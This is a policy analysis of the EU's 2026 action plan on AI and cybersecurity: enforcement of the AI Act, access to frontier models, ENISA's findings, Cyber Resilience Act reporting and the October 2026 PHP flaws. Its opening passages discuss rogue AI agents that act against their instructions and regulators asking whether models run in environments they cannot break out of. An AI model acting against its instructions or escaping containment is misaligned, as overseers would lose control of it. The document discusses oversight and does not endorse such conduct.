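On 9 October, Virkkunen said in an interview that Europe was "well equipped" for the safety and security of very capable models, because the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle" of them. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) presents this as a claim that existing rules can deal with rogue AI agents, which act against their instructions. She took the same position on cyberattacks in July, when she presented the plan without a new law.

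Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. This is probably the strongest practical objection. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The evaluation unit has 36 people, who would have to examine several companies' strongest systems at once. The two figures are not directly comparable, since other units also supervise these models.

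Others doubt that the powers would prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting a model's sale one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. A year-long investigation may therefore end with an order about a model nobody uses. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safety measures they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed a problem. Such an order would be much more useful because the Commission could apply it to how a company runs its tests.

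In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on these statements. The RubyGems case supports them on this point.

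The Scientific Panel, which advises the Commission, also warned Virkkunen in October that leading companies were investing in increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews. The evidence suggests that Virkkunen's claim holds much better for the text of the Act than for the AI Office's ability to enforce it, though even the text may not cover tests. It does not prove that the EU needs a new law.

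Virkkunen told the panel that the office's first requests also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That question could lead to better tests before anyone settles the legal dispute, because companies now know they may have to explain their arrangements.

### Newer models and the risk of losing them

Europeans still depend on the providers' own vetting for access to newer restricted models, such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, and they can face another wait with every new model. For example, Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos 5 before ENISA could log in to the old one.

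Techzine's September account of the delays mentions no US export order after the one in June. But the US government can also influence access without an order, for example by taking part in Anthropic's reviews of applicants or by making requests like the one it made to OpenAI in June.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent proposal by a group of experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe. It goes further than the Commission's planned Blueprint, which contains no guarantees. The proposal focuses on securing access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Uuk reports that one of the experts presented it on 18 November to the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

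Since August, the Commission has been able to have a model withdrawn when enforcing the AI Act, a risk that the action plan did not discuss. The plan's contingency measures cover only withdrawals by a provider or a foreign government. A grid operator that relied on the model for security scans would lose them just as it would under an American order. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk.

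The Commission could limit the disruption by restricting only a model's dangerous uses, or by letting vetted defenders keep using the model while the provider fixes the problem, much as the US government made early exceptions for American organisations in June.

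## August to December 2026: what was delivered, and the attacks of the autumn

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by negotiating with Anthropic, without waiting for the Blueprint that is supposed to make such access easier. Most of the plan's deadlines fall after early December 2026, including those for five of the nine key actions, which are due on 31 December.

In early December, a search by name for the Blueprint, the open-source campaign and the Grand Challenge found no announcement that any had launched. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the Commission could still publish the Blueprint in the last week of the year, and ENISA could start matching sponsors with open-source projects without announcing it.

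Two pieces of work had clearly begun. In July, ENISA (2026) published its first recommendations on frontier AI, which count towards Key Action 4. From 11 September, manufacturers had to report exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. OpenSSF (2026), an industry foundation for open-source security, describes how companies and maintainers were coping with the new duty.

The leads and dates in the table come from the European Commission's plan. "Not established" means the work may or may not have begun.

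| Key action | Who leads | Promised date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. EU evaluation capacity | Commission | 2027 | Not yet due; opening of the call not established |
| 2. Blueprint for access | Commission, with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; no publication found |
| 3. Testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; progress not established |
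| 4. Advice on AI-powered attacks | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 | Started: first recommendations from ENISA in July |
| 5. Handling of vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 | Changes for AI not established; reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act has started, according to OpenSSF |
| 6. Open-source campaign | ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; no launch found |
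| 7. Grand Challenge | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre and ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; no launch found |
| 8. Computing time at AI Factories | Commission and member states | None | Progress not established |
| 9. Training modules | Commission, with member states and industry | Last quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; progress not established |

A key action counts as "not delivered" only if it has missed a deadline, and none has. Key Actions 4 and 5 were due to start by the end of September, but neither has an end date, and ENISA could satisfy Key Action 4 with one paper a year.

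The plan also had little to do with the clearest progress. ENISA wrote its July recommendations before the Commission adopted the plan, and the reporting duty comes from a 2024 law.

The European Commission also says that three large research projects, which are not among the nine key actions, will start at the end of 2026 under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. They are to develop AI that detects attacks, responds to them and restores damaged systems, as well as tools that repair flaws automatically. Automatic repair is also the subject of the Grand Challenge, so the EU may soon be paying for repair tools through two channels. It would make sense for the research teams to test their tools in the competition.

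### The 96 million euro call

The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre opened its call for proposals on 1 September. CADE's *EU cybersecurity centre opens €96 million funding call* gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Million euros |
|---|---|
| AI security tools for small and medium-sized companies | 20 |
| AI security tools for public authorities, security teams and organisations under NIS2 | 15 |
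| Building capacity and complying with EU laws such as NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | 20 |
| Testing how prepared highly critical sectors are | 15 |
| National centres that support the cybersecurity community | 11 |
| Technology with both civilian and military uses | 10 |
| Regional hubs to protect undersea cables | 5 |

AI tools get 35 million euros, a little over a third of the total. They include systems that detect attacks, find vulnerabilities and help organisations recover.

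None of this money was available in the autumn of 2026. Applications close on 14 January 2027, and the Centre then has to assess the proposals and sign the grants, which usually takes several months. A hospital hoping to use one of the tools may have to wait until 2028.

The plan probably did not create this funding either. The call belongs to a work programme for 2025 to 2027, and the AI share presumably counts towards the 200 million euros that the Commission had already promised for AI and cybersecurity by the end of 2027.

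The 15 million euros for testing could have a more direct effect, since it can pay for simulated break-ins and for monitoring an organisation's vulnerabilities. But if a thorough test cost 50,000 euros, the whole amount would buy only 300, or about eleven per member state. A good AI tool could reach many more organisations for the same money, because software is cheaper to share than experts' time, provided somebody keeps maintaining it after the grant ends.

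### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Two months after the reporting duty began, many of the people affected were still working out which vulnerabilities they had to report, how the process worked and how manufacturers' duties differed from those of open-source stewards, according to OpenSSF. Stewards are organisations, typically foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Manufacturers, maintainers and foundations filled a workshop that OpenSSF's policy group held at an open-source conference in Prague, and a talk by two Nokia employees on what the Act requires of companies had standing room only.

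The first question causes trouble because a manufacturer has to report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and the evidence can be inconclusive. Suppose a hospital sends the maker of its appointment software a log with 40,000 strange requests from one night. The requests target a real flaw, but the log does not show whether any succeeded.

If the company decides at 5 pm on Friday that this is reliable evidence, it must give the authorities an early warning by 5 pm on Saturday and fuller information by 5 pm on Monday. If it first asks a specialist to examine the server, the deadlines might start a week later. Clear examples from ENISA would help reduce both reports of failed attacks from nervous companies and late reports of real attacks from relaxed ones.

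A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a library inside its product already has to report them, but the foundation that stewards the library probably does not have to until December 2027. Unless the manufacturer also tells the people who can fix the library, the authorities could know about the attacks before those people do. OpenSSF thinks that companies and open-source projects need more practical advice on working together when someone finds a vulnerability.

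Some manufacturers also keep their fixes to themselves because they do not want to reveal which components they use. AI makes this more dangerous, because an attacker can use a model to compare the product's old and new versions, find the library's flaw, and then target everyone else who uses the library. The people in Prague clearly preferred manufacturers to share fixes with the original project. A sponsor under the open-source campaign would work with the maintainers directly, which should make private fixes less common.

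The campaign could also address a question manufacturers raised about choosing components. OpenSSF's free Scorecard tool rates the security practices of open-source projects, but OpenSSF accepts that a score alone is not enough. A score doesn't show a small manufacturer what to do about a good library with only one maintainer. ENISA's planned list of critical components could at least direct help to such libraries and save each manufacturer from investigating them separately.

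The workshop is limited evidence of how well the duty is working. People who attend a session on a new law are more likely than others to have questions about it, and a company can be unsure about the rules and still report on time.

The first reports also cannot show whether AI is causing more attacks. Manufacturers had no EU-wide duty to report exploited vulnerabilities before September, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. ENISA will not be able to make a fair comparison until the autumn of 2027, and even then part of any increase may come from companies getting used to the rules.

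### What ENISA found about attackers

On 10 November, ENISA presented its report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) reports that AI is industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Software can repeat work that a skilled person once did by hand for each target.

Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reports that criminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages, fake voices and videos, and build websites that trick people into downloading malware. They also use automation to find vulnerabilities faster and develop malicious software. The action plan mainly addresses these last two uses. Faster patching would not stop an accountant from transferring money after a fake video call that seemed to come from the boss.

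ENISA rated the threat to the EU as "substantial". Under its definition, this means that attackers may target organisations directly or exploit recently discovered vulnerabilities in their systems, and that serious disruption of essential services is a realistic possibility.

A second ENISA report, the *Threat Landscape 2026*, is dated September 2026. It covers activity that the agency observed during 2025, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). Its data ends before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the report can't show how the models of 2026 affected the number of attacks. ENISA expected attackers to use new AI models more often, but ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, still did the most short-term damage.

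The number of incidents is a poor guide to the danger, because one attack that encrypts a hospital's patient records can do more harm than hundreds that flood websites with traffic until they stop responding. Kitson reports that politically motivated hackers were responsible for most of the activity. They mainly used flooding attacks of this kind and generally did little damage.

National cybersecurity agencies reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, which fits ENISA's expectation. The size of the rise is hard to measure. Victims usually can't see the tools behind an attack, so investigators have to infer the use of AI from clues such as the attack's speed or the number of organisations hit at once. Investigators are also looking for AI much harder than they were a year ago.

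The companies that run the models have better evidence, because they can see what their users ask for. In the plan, the European Commission says ENISA should explore ways to help AI providers share information about threats, but this is not a key action and has no date. The idea may deserve more attention than it got, because a provider that notices someone using its model to attack hospital software could warn the hospitals before any of them detected a break-in. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, said in November that the findings showed "the need for timely information sharing and coordination", according to EconoTimes.

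### How well prepared the member states are

ENISA also scores member states on their cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources. The average in 2026 was 71.53 out of 100, and ENISA said most countries had reached a mature or advanced level.

A weak country can go unnoticed in a reassuring average. If 26 member states scored 73 and the other scored 33, the average would still be about 71.5. Attackers can target the weakest country, where a company may supply software or services to the other 26.

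The index also does not measure how quickly organisations fix security flaws. A country can have a good response team and well-trained officials while its companies take months to install patches. The slow IT service providers in the ENISA survey that Zorz reported matter out of proportion to their number, because each may run the computers of dozens of hospitals, town halls or small manufacturers that have no security staff.

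Many of these providers take more than three months to patch critical systems. Attacks begin an average of one week before the patch is released, according to figures CERT-EU cites. At that average, a provider that installs the patch 90 days after its release leaves its customers exposed for about 97 days.

ENISA's recommendations in November were close to the Commission's position in July. They include strict enforcement of existing laws, better protection of critical infrastructure, fewer risks from suppliers and foreign dependencies, and stronger emergency capabilities. ENISA also wants better education and training, so that ordinary people are harder to deceive. This would do more against fake video calls than anything in the action plan, whose only training measure is for security professionals.

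### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes came out.

The case is a useful test of the plan because defenders had a head start and then lost part of it. The researchers found the flaws without help from the Blueprint, so finding them was not the problem in this case. Better access to restricted models might still let a European agency or hosting company find the next such flaws itself.

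The plan's disclosure measures become relevant at the next step, when the finders and developers have to keep the flaws secret. Even a leak without an exploit can be dangerous. PHP's source code is public, so an attacker who hears a rumour about which part contains the flaw knows where to point an AI model. Searching one small part could take an hour, rather than the days it might take to search the whole program.

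Key Action 5 includes a review of the rules for coordinated disclosure. New rules could limit who gets advance notice and require a plan for leaks, such as publishing a temporary protection immediately and releasing the patch early. PHP's developers made an emergency release without such rules. A written plan would probably help smaller projects more, because their maintainers may never have handled a leak before. It is unclear whether the review had begun by October, though NIS2 already required every member state to have a disclosure policy.

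The Commission will have to decide how much to tell operators of critical infrastructure about a serious flaw before it becomes public. Operators would like advance notice, but it makes leaks more likely. PHP is so widely used that even a short list of its important users would contain thousands of organisations. It would be safer to tell them which day an urgent update is coming without saying what it fixes.

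At the third step, the developers have to write and test the patches. A sponsor's engineer or a good AI repair tool could save time here, but the open-source campaign and the Grand Challenge were not due until the last quarter, and neither was known to have launched. PHP may have needed them less than other open-source projects do, because it is one of the best-known and companies already pay some of its developers. After a leak about a library with two volunteers, users could wait much longer for patches.

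The last step is to install the patches. A large hosting company can update thousands of websites in a day. A hospital that runs its own website may have to test its appointment page first, and a site that uses a very old version of PHP might not get a fix at all. ENISA had already published advice in July on automatic patching and isolating outdated systems. The advice fits these cases well, but it is voluntary. NIS2 was also in force, but it does not cover most small companies with a website.

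An example with invented numbers shows which of these steps matters most. Suppose the developers of a program learn of a flaw on day 0, somebody leaks it on day 9, and the patch comes out on day 14. With a sponsor's help, the patch could come out on day 10. The table gives the time between the leak and the installation of the patch.

| Organisation | Patch on day 14 | Patch on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
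| Hosting company that installs it after 1 day | 6 days | 2 days |
| Hospital that installs it after 7 days | 12 days | 8 days |
| Hospital that installs it after 90 days | 95 days | 91 days |

The sponsor reduces the hosting company's exposure by two thirds but barely changes the slowest hospital's. If that hospital installed patches within a week, its exposure would fall from 95 days to 12, even without a sponsor.

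The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had been in force for about a month when the PHP fixes came out, but it helps only once attacks begin. If a manufacturer whose product contains PHP then files a report, national response teams could warn other users and tell them what to look for. After such a warning, the hospital that takes 90 days to install a patch might install it that afternoon.
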